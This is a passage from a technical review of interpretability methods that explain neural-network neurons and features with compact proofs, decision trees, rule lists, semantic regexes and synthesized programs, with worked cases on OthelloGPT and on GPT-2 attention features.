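The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third reduces the number of operations by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points.

A proof has to cover the worst case for anything its explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most harmful values possible. For the toy neuron's three-leaf tree, suppose the next layer's cut-off is 0.3 and the proof uses only the fact that the tree's predictions are never off by more than 0.2. The proof can't rule out an error at the leaf that predicts 0.2, which covers a quarter of inputs, so it guarantees the right answer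 for only 75% of inputs. The tree actually gives the right answer for 87.5%.

More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Some proofs replace a matrix that controls the network's attention with its largest component. The bounds were higher for networks where this component was more dominant, even when the proofs were equally long. However, a bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The 70.2% guarantee fell to 34.9% when the proof left out one algebraic trick for adding quantities that vary by different amounts, though the proof's length stayed about the same.

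The researchers identify accumulating errors as the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. The attention matrix is a product of several matrices, and approximating the whole product causes little error. But when they approximated each factor separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound became useless. In practice the errors mostly don't add up like this, but there may be no short explanation of why.

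Later work used the method to compare rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) presents a new explanation of networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as permutations. This explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat compact proofs as a general way to evaluate the accuracy and simplicity of explanations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how, in principle, to construct such proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features shared by several layers. It also derives a measure of the error that arises when several features affect the same MLP neuron.

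### Exact trees

A decision tree can reproduce some networks exactly. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For all inputs that turn on the same units, the network computes the same linear formula. Monke and colleagues' algorithm, RENTT, builds a tree that tests whether each unit is on, one after another, and stores the matching formula at each leaf.

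A complete tree for 12 units would have 2¹² = 4,096 leaves. RENTT builds only the branches that the training data reach, and adds others if new inputs require them. For eight networks with 12 hidden units each, the trees had between 39 and 398 nodes. For a network with 96 hidden units that predicts forest type, the tree had 7,638,684 nodes, about 13 for each of the 581,012 examples in the dataset. Both the tree and the network were 88% accurate.

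Even the small trees are hard to read, because each test compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Monke and colleagues make them readable by summarising the formulas at the leaves. For a single input, they multiply each feature by its weight to find how much the feature contributes to the output. They also average these contributions and the weights over a region or the whole dataset.

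The contributions for a single input are exact, but the averages can hide what the tree does. For example, if a network computes the absolute value of *x*, the tree has one leaf for negative numbers, with weight −1, and one for positive numbers, with weight 1. The average weight of *x* is then 0, although *x* completely determines the output.

### Continuous inputs and sharp boundaries

Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studied the opposite problem of approximating a tree with a network. The networks had one hidden layer, and the trees output 1 inside a box-shaped region and 0 outside. Kumar measured a function's complexity by its Radon total variation, which is roughly how much its slope changes in all directions. For a network, this corresponds to the smallest total weight size that can produce the function.

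Hard boundaries have infinite complexity on this measure. In one dimension, a jump from 0 to 1 can be approximated by a ramp of width *ε*. The slope rises from 0 to 1/*ε* and falls back to 0, a total change of 2/*ε*, which grows without limit as the ramp narrows. Kumar proved that a tree's output has infinite complexity in any number of dimensions. With more than one dimension, some ways of smoothing the boundaries still leave the complexity infinite. Blurring the whole function makes it finite, but Kumar's bound on it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

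The difficulty disappears if the network only has to classify points correctly. Kumar constructed a smooth function of finite complexity that equals 1 inside the box and is lower everywhere outside, so a cut-off at 1 recovers the box exactly. A simple function can therefore classify every point correctly without closely matching the tree's output near the boundary.

Trees have the reverse problem with smooth activations. If an activation is proportional to one uniformly distributed input, a tree with *k* leaves has an R² of at most 1 − 1/*k*². It needs 4 leaves to reach 0.94 and 10 to reach 0.99, whereas a linear formula needs only one term.

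Neither problem arises when the inputs are yes-or-no predicates, such as whether a square is empty, because they take no values between 0 and 1. A single ReLU unit can then compute "A AND B" exactly as max(0, A + B − 1). The conflict does matter for trees that test continuous quantities, such as the activations of other features.

### Soft and optimal trees

A soft decision tree sends each input partly down both branches and averages the results. If a test sends an input 70% towards a leaf with the value 1 and 30% towards a leaf with the value 0, the prediction is 0.7. This lets the tree follow gradual changes without using many tests to approximate them in steps.

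In *Explaining Neural Networks without Access to Training Data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2022) note that soft trees usually agree with a network more closely than standard trees do, but are more complex because each test combines several features. They propose soft trees that test one feature at a time as a compromise. A reader still has to combine several leaves to get a prediction from such a tree, so comparing it with a standard tree by number of leaves makes it look simpler than it is.

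Optimal trees lower the error without making the surrogate harder to read. An optimal method searches for the best complete tree of a given size, so it will find the four-leaf tree for a neuron that is active when exactly one of A and B is true. Greedy fitting can miss this tree because it chooses one test at a time.

Finding an optimal tree can take far more computation than building a greedy one. A full tree of depth 4 has 15 tests, so 320 predicates allow up to 320¹⁵, or about 4 × 10³⁷, combinations. A greedy program considers at most 15 × 320 = 4,800 tests. Vidal and Ferry explain that solvers can avoid checking every combination by proving that whole groups cannot contain the best answer. They report that better algorithms and hardware have made leading solvers for one common type of problem between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Scale is still a challenge,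 and explaining thousands of neurons means solving a separate problem for each. Running an optimal method on a small sample of neurons would show how much of the greedy trees' error is avoidable.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019), Cynthia Rudin challenged the assumption that simple models have to be less accurate. In Kumar's summary, Rudin argues that the trade-off is overstated and that people should use models that are interpretable by design.

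The Rashomon effect supports this view. Vidal and Ferry explain that many prediction tasks have many models with nearly the same accuracy but different structures. People can then choose a simple one and lose almost no accuracy. In a medical or credit decision, the goal is to predict an outcome in the world, so a simple model that does this well can replace the network.

Explaining an activation has a different goal, which is to predict the activation itself. Another model that performs the same task equally well may compute something entirely different. For example, the simple rules that nearly matched the accuracy of the tabular model TabICLv2 could replace it, but they do not show how it works.

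Many trees can also predict an activation almost equally well, but here the choice between them matters more. If D nearly always agrees with A, a small tree that tests D may have the same R² as a larger one that tests A and its exceptions. Choosing the smaller tree would then give the wrong explanation of a neuron that depends on A.

Rudin's objection applies to activations when the neuron follows a short rule, or when better predicates or search reveal one. Once the surrogate captures that rule, the frontier is flat and further branches add nothing. A researcher who finds a steep frontier should therefore try other predicates, a linear formula and an optimal tree before concluding that the neuron is complicated.

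## Worked case: neurons of a network that plays Othello

OthelloGPT, the network that Singh and colleagues studied, is a transformer, the same type of network as a language model. It has 25 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, each with 2,048 MLP neurons. It first appeared in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). It was trained on 20 million games in which both players chose legal moves at random, according to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026). The network receives only the list of moves so far and predicts the next one. Every legal move is equally likely, so the ideal prediction gives each of the *K* legal moves a probability of 1/*K*.

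The network is large enough to be hard to understand, but its task has exact rules, so a program can check any statement about the board. Singh and colleagues report that it predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy, although Cao and colleagues found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises to about 7% near the end of a game.

Linear probes can also read the board from the network's activations if they use the right predicates. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compares two ways of describing a square. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were at most 75.0% accurate. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" refers to the player about to move, reached 99.6%. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. No weighted sum of "mine" and whose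 turn it is can express this condition, so a linear probe for "black" will perform poorly on a network that stores "mine", even if the network tracks the colours well.

Nanda and colleagues then edited the activations along the probe's directions to change the represented owner of one disc. They counted the mismatches between the network's top predictions and the legal moves on the edited board. The average fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it, so the network uses this representation to predict moves.

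These results are for the version trained on random games. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games. That version may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board.

### The rule behind one neuron

The neuron with the three conditions on A4, B4 and C4 is L1N421 (neuron 421 in layer 1). *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* examines how it works. The investigator began with a position in which a probe gave C4 roughly equal chances of belonging to either player after layer 0, but correctly assigned it to the opponent after layer 1. The investigator then split this change into the contributions of single neurons and found L1N421, whose output pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". Much of its input came from a layer-0 neuron that is active when a player moves to A4.

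This makes sense as a rule of thumb because a move to A4 often flips adjacent discs in that line, and those discs then belong to the opponent of whoever moves next.

The investigator checked the rule on 50 games. L1N421 was active almost every time a player moved to A4. In all six exceptions, B4 or C4 was empty. Another layer-0 neuron suppresses L1N421 when B4 is empty, using information that three attention heads bring from earlier moves. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that copy information between positions in the sequence.) The investigator did not look for the corresponding mechanism for C4.

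In seven other games, B4 or C4 was occupied but belonged to the player about to move. L1N421 was still active and pushed the representation in the wrong direction, which later layers corrected. The three-condition rule therefore describes the neuron well, although it is false as a statement about Othello. Correcting "occupied" to the condition under which discs actually flip would make the tree a worse description of the neuron.

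The rule also explains only about 22% of the change in C4 between the two layers. L1N421 supplied about 37% of that change, and about 60% of the neuron's activation came from the move to A4 (0.37 × 0.60 ≈ 0.22).

Lin and colleagues (2024), whose work Singh and colleagues extended, found many neurons with such rules. Some neurons in layers 4 to 6 detect a pattern of discs that makes a particular move legal. Their best guess was that OthelloGPT has learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that are each often right and correct one another's mistakes. They could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

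### Trees for every neuron

Singh and colleagues tried to find such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree with at most four tests on any path, using 6,000 games and 320 yes-or-no inputs per position. These trees scored higher than both the lasso and RIPPER. Trees that used linear probe readings instead of the true board did about as well, as expected, since the two agree on more than 99% of squares.

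In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had trees with an R² above 0.7. Neurons that fit rules were most common in layers 5 and 6, where the network works out which moves are legal. A typical rule names a diagonal: C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the player's own, so a move to C0 would trap the disc on D1. (This example numbers the squares from 0.)

The remaining 1,135 neurons had lower scores. Singh and colleagues think these neurons probably take part in computations that are more distributed or do not follow rules. That is plausible, but a low R² has other possible causes. The rule may need more than four conditions, or the neuron may respond to too many different patterns for 16 leaves. The neuron may also depend on something that none of the 320 inputs represents. For example, Lin and colleagues found neurons that follow the stage of the game more than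 the moves played. The move number is not among the inputs, so a tree can only estimate it from which squares are full.

### Comparing the trees with the neurons' weights

A tree can predict well while testing the wrong squares, so Singh and colleagues looked for independent evidence of which squares each neuron reads. A neuron's input weights form a vector, and each probe direction, such as "E2 is mine", is also a vector. A high cosine similarity between them means that the neuron responds to that property of the board. For each neuron, they kept the properties whose similarity was more than two standard deviations from the mean, and compared this set *P* with the set *T* of properties that the tree relies on most. They used two scores:

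- Containment is the share of *P* that is also in *T*.
- The Jaccard index is the number of properties in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

If *P* has four members and *T* has three, two of which are in *P*, containment is 2/4 = 0.5 and the Jaccard index is 2/5 = 0.4. A method that listed all 320 inputs would have a containment of 1 but a Jaccard index of 4/320. Trees scored higher than the lasso and RIPPER on both measures.

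Singh and colleagues treat the probe-derived sets as ground truth, and one of their experiments supports this choice. When they removed the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new probe, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three states. The probes therefore seem unlikely to have missed a second linear copy of the board.

But the reference has limits. The cut-off of two standard deviations is arbitrary, and a neuron that depends weakly on many squares may have few properties that exceed it. The weights also show only what a neuron could respond to directly. Whether it does respond depends on which properties occur together and how strongly the network represents them. The comparison also can't distinguish "A AND B" from "A OR B", since both mention the same two properties. And because the trees and the probes share one vocabulary,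 if a neuron depends on something outside that vocabulary, its tree and reference set can agree and both be wrong.

The two sets also don't show what a neuron does with its information. Singh and colleagues ranked neurons by how well their trees matched the condition "G2 was flipped". The top two neurons wrote "G2 is theirs" into the network's board representation, as one might guess. The next two were active at the same times but had different effects.

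### Replacing neurons by their trees

Singh and colleagues tested substitution by taking the neurons with an R² above 0.7 and replacing their activations with the trees' predictions, one layer after another. They did this once from the first layer forward and once from the last layer backward, leaving out layer 7, which seems to do a final clean-up that simple rules explain poorly. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, and the KL divergence from its original output stayed low. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their mean activations, performance dropped sharply, most in layers 5 and 6.

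The two kinds of ablation agree, which is reassuring because the choice of replacement value can change the result. The neurons clearly matter, and the trees preserve most of what later layers use from them. But the other neurons kept running normally, so the test does not show that trees could replace a whole layer. Neither the test nor the R² scores included a comparison with trees shuffled among neurons.

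The trees also had the advantage that a program calculated their inputs from the true board, whereas the original neurons relied on what earlier layers had computed. If substitutions in layers 0 to 4 damaged the network's representation of the board, the trees in layers 5 and 6 would still have received the correct one. Trees that read the board from probes in the altered network would provide a stricter test when several layers change at once.

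### Removing the neurons that a rule names

In their other causal test, Singh and colleagues checked whether a rule identifies the neurons responsible for a particular prediction. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns of three squares that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly assigned one as the target and the other as the control. They then used the trees to list neurons whose rules are true when the target pattern is present.

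They set those neurons to zero in two groups of positions from 500 test games. The first group had the target pattern but not the control pattern, and the second had the reverse. The move was legal in both groups, so if the trees are right, its probability should fall much further in the first.

The table gives the average fall in the move's logit (its score before the network converts scores to probabilities) and in its probability. The other rows give the share of positions in which the probability fell below 10%, 5% or 1% of its original value.

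| Effect on the move | All 60 squares: target | All 60 squares: control | 48 outer squares: target | 48 outer squares: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Below 10% of original | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Below 5% of original | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Below 1% of original | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

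The effect is specific to the target pattern. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 1.854 in the move's logit divides the odds of the move by about 6.4, while the control's fall of 0.682 divides them by about 2.

The paper's abstract describes the effect as roughly five to ten times stronger than in the control condition. Only the two strictest criteria on the outer squares give ratios in that range. Over all 60 squares, the ratios in the table range from 1.8 to 3.9. Singh and colleagues decided to report the outer squares separately after seeing weak results for the 12 squares around the centre, so the figures for all 60 are the fairer estimate. The two sets of figures also cannot both be unweighted averages over squares from the same run. Even if none of the inner squares met the 1% criterion, the outer ones alone would bring the overall average to 6.2%, more than the reported 5.8%.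 Randomly reassigning the patterns for the second set might account for this discrepancy.

Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two-thirds of the target positions, which matters more than the exact ratio. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of predicting these moves. So the list of neurons can be incomplete even if their rules are correct. Switching off the listed neurons would not reliably stop the network from recognising a diagonal, and their rules would only partly explain why it predicted the move.

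### Trees for transcoder features

A neuron may fit a tree poorly because it combines several unrelated features. In his UCLA master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) tried to avoid this by separating the features first. He trained a six-layer network on a smaller, 6×6 board, and it predicted legal moves with 99.62% accuracy. For each layer, he trained a transcoder to replace the MLP and a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the activations after the layer. Using the output of any of these in place of the original activations lowered accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points.

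He then fitted trees that predict whether each feature is active, using about 700 predicates and allowing up to ten tests on a path. The table gives the share of features whose trees exceeded each F1 score.

| Layer | Transcoder features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.95 | F1 above 0.90 | Autoencoder, F1 above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 64.4% | 75.7% | 28.2% |
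| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 61.7% | 67.5% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 41.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 35.6% | 57.6% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 24.2% | 70.8% | 6.8% |

At the strictest cut-off, the share falls steadily with depth. Zhang concludes that early layers hold simple facts and later ones hold complex, distributed representations. But with a cut-off of 0.90, the transcoder's share falls until layer 3 and then rises again. Zhang notes that most of the layer-5 trees in that column are too deep and complex for people to understand, so the rise reflects both how large the trees are allowed to grow and how the features behave.

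Many of the near-perfect rules in layer 0 are very simple. One feature is active until a player has moved to either of two particular squares. The network can compute this directly from the list of moves, so a perfect tree for this feature does little to explain how the network determines who owns each disc. The percentages also leave out rarely active features. The 150 layer 0 features with an F1 above 0.99 are 28% of the 543 that were ever active.

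Zhang argues that mixed neurons largely explain why Singh and colleagues' trees reached an R² of only around 0.8 while his own exceeded an F1 of 0.99. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because the board, network, predicates and permitted depth all differ, and F1 ignores how strongly a feature is active. Zhang also sampled equal numbers of active and inactive examples, which understates false positives for rarely active features and so inflates F1. Fitting the same kind of tree to the raw neurons of the 6×6 network, and scoring both sets of trees on ordinary positions, would show how much the transcoders help.

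Zhang also ran six interventions to check that the network uses the features. In one, he swapped the activations of two layer-0 features, "the move is 32" and "the move is 18", just after a player had moved to square 32. The probability of the moves that only square 32 made legal fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move that square 18 would have made legal rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In another, he set nine layer-4 features about the owner of one square to zero, and the probability of a move that was illegal on the real board rose from 0.02% to 7.37%. The same intervention in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. The changes were large and specific, but all six interventions used features he had selected in a single game, so they do not show how many of the other features the network uses.

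### Computation that is not in any one neuron

Some evidence suggests that rules for single neurons, even taken together, will never explain the whole network. Singh and colleagues themselves cite Maar (2025), who identified a mechanism that carries information about who owns each disc from earlier moves to the current one. Attention heads seem to take something like a weighted average of a square's past states, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. A rough model of this mechanism agreed with the real attention layers on about 82% of occupied squares. A tree fitted to an MLP neuron cannot describe this average, because the attention heads compute it.

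Maar also tested local rules directly. Each rule described a certain number of discs flipping in a certain direction, up to a disc on a named square. He matched neurons to these rules by their average activations, then fixed all the other neurons in the layer at their means. If the matched neurons computed the flips, the network should still have computed them correctly. It did no better than when every neuron was fixed at its mean, except in later layers, where many neurons had been left intact.

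This is evidence against the idea that a few neurons per rule are enough to flip discs, but Maar considers it only mild evidence against the bag of heuristics. He tested one narrow family of rules, and his way of matching neurons to rules may have missed many neurons that contribute. The result is also compatible with Singh and colleagues' trees, because a neuron can follow a clear rule without being sufficient for the computation it takes part in. L1N421, for example, accounts for 37% of one change.

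Nanda and colleagues found a different sign of additional mechanisms. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. This would not happen if the network always worked out the board before choosing legal moves. They suggest that simpler shortcuts may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in late positions, so the network seems to use the shortcuts alongside the board representation rather than in place of it.

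### What the cut-off and the predicates decide in advance

The statement that about half of layer 5 follows rules depends on the R² threshold of 0.7 that Singh and colleagues chose. That value is arbitrary and leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. It also does not separate rules from sums. A neuron that is active only when five independent predicates are all true follows a clear rule, but it fails because four tests are too few for the tree to reach an R² of 0.7. A neuron that counts how many of five such predicates are true has no such rule, but it passes because the same tree can account for four of the five and reach 0.8.

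The depth limit also favours short lines of discs. A tree needs *k* + 2 tests to confirm that a move traps *k* discs in one line, because it has to check the empty square, the *k* opposing discs and the player's own disc at the far end. Four tests are enough for one or two trapped discs. A neuron that responded only to longer lines would need a deeper tree, unless a few squares happened to predict the rest. The patterns in the ablation test had three squares, so the trees could express them in full.

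Singh and colleagues' predicates each describe a single square, so each tree has to combine them explicitly, but some of Zhang's 700 predicates summarise the whole board, including the number of legal moves. One layer-1 feature has the rule "at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves", with an F1 of 0.959. The rule is short because the predicate already contains the calculation that the network has to learn.

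Zhang compared each tree with a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 trees, to find out whether the trees or the predicates limited the scores. Both scored above 0.9 for about 70% of the features. Neither scored above 0.9 for 13% of the transcoder features and 20% of the autoencoder features, which Zhang attributes to missing predicates. This is the most likely explanation, although forests also struggle with sums of many predicates and with features that have few active examples. But adding more predicates like the number of legal moves could raise F1 without making the explanations better.

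## Worked case: rules and short descriptions for language-model features

A program can compute a short list of predicates that covers everything on an Othello board, but no such list exists for text. A feature of a language model may depend on a word, a topic, a writing style or a combination that nobody has named, so researchers have to find the predicates as well as fit the rules.

Rules can use features that the network has already learned as their predicates. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) does this for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. At each token, a head gives that token and all earlier ones weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted sum of information copied from them. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on each head's output, and the rules explain these output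 features. The predicates are input features from a published sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features for the activations that enter the layer.

### How key and query features form a rule

Two numbers link the input features to an output feature, and both come directly from the network's weights:

- The attention score *s*(*q*, *k*) is how strongly the head attends from a token with feature *q*, the query feature, to a token with feature *k*, the key feature.
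- The value score *v*(*k*) is how much attending to a token with feature *k* raises the output feature.

Let *f*ₖ(*i*) be the activation of input feature *k* at token *i*, and let *a*ᵢ be the attention that the current token *t* gives to token *i*. Leaving out the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the output feature's activation is

ReLU( Σᵢ *a*ᵢ Σₖ *f*ₖ(*i*) *v*(*k*) ), where *a*ᵢ is proportional to exp( Σ *f*_q(*t*) *f*ₖ(*i*) *s*(*q*, *k*) ),

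and the last sum runs over all pairs of query and key features. The output feature will therefore be active if the current token has a feature *q*, an earlier token has a feature *k*, and both *s*(*q*, *k*) and *v*(*k*) are high. Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule and write it "[*k*] … [*q*]", where the dots stand for any number of tokens.

There are about 604 million possible pairs, so the program considers only 10,000 of them for each output feature. It takes the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. It then ranks the pairs in one of two ways. The weight-based ranking multiplies the two scores. The gradient-based ranking measures, on a small training set, how much a slight increase in each pair's attention score would raise the output feature. The final description joins the top pairs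 with OR, like the formulas for Othello neurons.

### The "If … then" feature

One feature in the first layer is highly active on "then" in "If that's his attitude, then". The table shows some of its highest-scoring pairs, with the product of their scores.

| Key feature | Value score | Query feature | Attention score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If | 0.139 | then | 0.132 | 0.0183 |
| If | 0.139 | Then | 0.089 | 0.0124 |
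| If | 0.139 | you | 0.088 | 0.0122 |
| Both | 0.108 | én | 0.076 | 0.0082 |

Input features in the first layer correspond closely to single tokens, so the researchers could name each one after the tokens that activate it most. At "then", the query feature for "then" is active, and the key feature for "If" was active a few tokens earlier. Both scores are positive, so the rule predicts that the output feature is active. In "We ate and then", the rule does not predict that the output feature is active, because there is no "If".

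The single rule "[If] … [then]" explains all three example texts in the paper. A longer description would also predict activity at "you" in "If you want to take the risk", and only test data can show whether that is right. The pairs for "Both" look less meaningful. Two of the top query features for "Both" seem to stand for positions 69 and 81 in the text, but the researchers used sequences of only 64 tokens, so these rules would never apply. High-scoring weights can therefore add conditions that lengthen an explanation but make no difference on the data.

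### Absence and counting rules

A word can also suppress a feature. Another feature in the first layer follows the rule "[://] … [com]", so it is active near the end of web addresses, but its activation falls if "twitter" appears in the sequence. The key feature for "://" has a value score of 0.119 and an attention score of 0.079, while the one for "twitter" has a value score of −0.007 and a higher attention score of 0.097.

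Suppose the query feature's activation is 100, both key features' activations are 1, and no other token receives attention. Without "twitter", all the attention goes to "://" and the sum inside the ReLU is 0.119. With "twitter", the attention on "://" falls to 1/(1 + e^1.8), or about 14%, and the sum falls to 0.011. "Twitter" lowers the feature mostly by drawing attention away from the token that would raise it, and has little direct effect.

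Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule and the suppressing feature a distractor. Skip-gram rules joined by OR can't express it, but a rule list can:

```
IF "twitter" occurred earlier THEN inactive
ELSE IF "://" occurred earlier AND the current token is "com" THEN active
ELSE inactive
```

An investigator who reads only the texts with the highest activations is likely to miss the exception, because those texts rarely contain the distractor.

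The paper gives different figures for how common distractors are. Its abstract reports them for over a quarter of features in the first layer, its introduction for over a third of skip-gram features, and its results section for the majority. All three figures come from a rough search that considered only each feature's highest-scoring pair. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and the feature's activation was lower on average in those texts. In a first-layer intervention test, the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of texts that matched the rule. The activation fell further with each copy, which is good evidence that the distractors cause the drop.

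Counting rules arise because the attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose a head divides its attention between copies of one word and the token at the start of the text, which attracts four times as much attention as a single copy. With *n* copies, their combined share is *n*/(*n* + 4), which is 0.20 for one copy, 0.33 for two and 0.50 for four. A feature that activates only when this share exceeds 0.3 therefore needs at least two copies. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that tends to activate more strongly when "games" appears several times. They gave only a few examples of counting rules and did not measure how common such rules are.

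### What happens as rules are added

The researchers tested whether skip-gram rules could predict if an output feature was active, using 100 features from each head. Because the descriptions joined skip-gram pairs with OR, adding a pair could not lower recall, but it could add false positives. Recall rose as they added pairs. The gradient-based ranking reached high recall with fewer pairs than the weight-based ranking, but with lower precision. In later layers, F1 was generally lower and the descriptions needed more pairs.

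They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. A list that long is complex compared with the Othello trees, which had at most 16 leaves. However, a reader can skim 100 variations on "vehicle … cruise" more easily than 100 unrelated conditions.

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their precision scores are too high, because half the test examples were those on which the feature was most active. They also set precision to 1 when a description made no positive predictions, which raises the average for very short descriptions.

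The rules become harder to read in later layers. An input feature there reflects what earlier layers have computed, so it no longer corresponds to a single token and needs its own label. Tracing it back through earlier attention layers makes the rules longer, and the method doesn't cover the MLPs in between.

### From simulated descriptions to patterns and programs

A sentence can describe a feature without a fixed list of predicates, but a person or model then has to interpret it. In OpenAI's 2023 method, GPT-4 interpreted the description of a neuron by simulating the neuron's activations from it. OpenAI found that scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation using the neuron's activations on them. Even so, its explanations were worse than those written by people.

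The high-scoring explanations that Huang and colleagues tested had an average F1 of 0.56. One neuron's explanation was "days of the week", but the neuron was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence and inactive on "Thursday" in another. Huang and colleagues also point out that the wording can be ambiguous. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2003, so a person has to decide before testing the claim. A rule that lists the years avoids this ambiguity.

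They also grouped neurons with similar explanations and trained a linear probe to predict the described concept from each group's activations. F1 was 0.73 with 16 neurons chosen by their explanations and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from the same layer. Much of the higher score for groups therefore came from the probe and from having more neurons, not from the explanations.

In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) found that simulation was still the most widespread automated test. They also found growing demand for tests that intervene on the model.

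Explanations made of token patterns don't need a simulator. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) used n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens that a program can find in a text with very little computation. A plain n-gram such as "expected to" works well for a feature that detects a phrase, but it can't describe a feature that detects a topic or a pattern like "If … then", where the number of tokens in between varies.

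#### Semantic regexes

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a language for describing features that falls between token patterns and free text. The language is modelled on regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all forms of a word, and a "field" matches a category such as colours. A description can put these in sequence, allow alternatives or require a context. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches any time followed by "p.m.". The researchers developed the language after looking through thousands of features by hand.

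GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and judged which texts they matched. The semantic regexes had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for descriptions from the better of two methods that used ordinary sentences. The regexes were also more consistent, with the model writing identical ones 33.6% of the time when it described the same feature from different samples of text. It never wrote identical descriptions with that sentence method.

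The regexes appear slightly less accurate than natural language in Boggust and colleagues' averages, although the researchers conclude that the two are equally accurate. The regexes scored below the better of the two sentence methods in 17 of 18 comparisons (six scores on each of three sets of features). Detection measures how accurately a description separates activating texts from random ones. On this score, the regexes averaged 0.79 to 0.81, compared with 0.85 to 0.86 for the better sentence method. The regexes generally beat the other sentence method on detection, but not on every score.

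Readers may still learn more from regexes than from sentences. In a study with 24 AI specialists and 12 features, participants wrote three phrases they expected to activate a feature and one near miss they expected not to. For 9 of the 12 features, the difference between the highest activation on the three phrases and the activation on the near miss was at least as large when participants saw a regex as when they saw a sentence. Everyone who saw the regex for times included "p.m.", while one person who saw the sentence wrote about the evening and left it out. The study used only features with accurate descriptions of both kinds, so it tested how readable the formats are rather than how often they are right.

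#### Programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used full Python programs. They showed a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, examples of where an attention head attends and asked for a program that predicts this from the text alone, with access to standard tools for analysing grammar. They scored each program by intersection over union (IoU), which adds up the smaller of the true and predicted weights for each pair of tokens and divides by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a program puts all the weight on the first token, the IoU is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54.

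Generating 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150. But the best program for a head was one written for a different head for 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. In GPT-2, choosing from the whole library raised the average IoU from 0.46 to 0.61 according to the paper's appendix, though its main text gives 0.69 for the best programs. Searching a large library therefore contributed a lot to the fit, beyond the language model's reading of each head's examples.

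Hayes and colleagues then replaced attention heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the best-fitting programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, using the programs did less damage at every replacement level tested than setting the same heads' outputs to zero. In TinyLlama, the programs had no advantage until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Many of the heads replaced before that point attend mainly to the first token, and the researchers think the model hardly needs them.

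This is stronger evidence than a matching score alone, but a program predicts only where a head attends. The network still computes what the head copies from those tokens, so a program could pass the test without explaining that information.

### Replacing a layer's activations with simulated ones

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) applied the same kind of substitution test to sentence descriptions. They trained a transcoder on the sixth-layer MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The transcoder has 32,768 features, of which only 32 can be active on any token. It also has a linear shortcut from input to output, which improved its approximation of the MLP.

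For each text, they tried to predict all 32,768 activations at the last token from the features' explanations:

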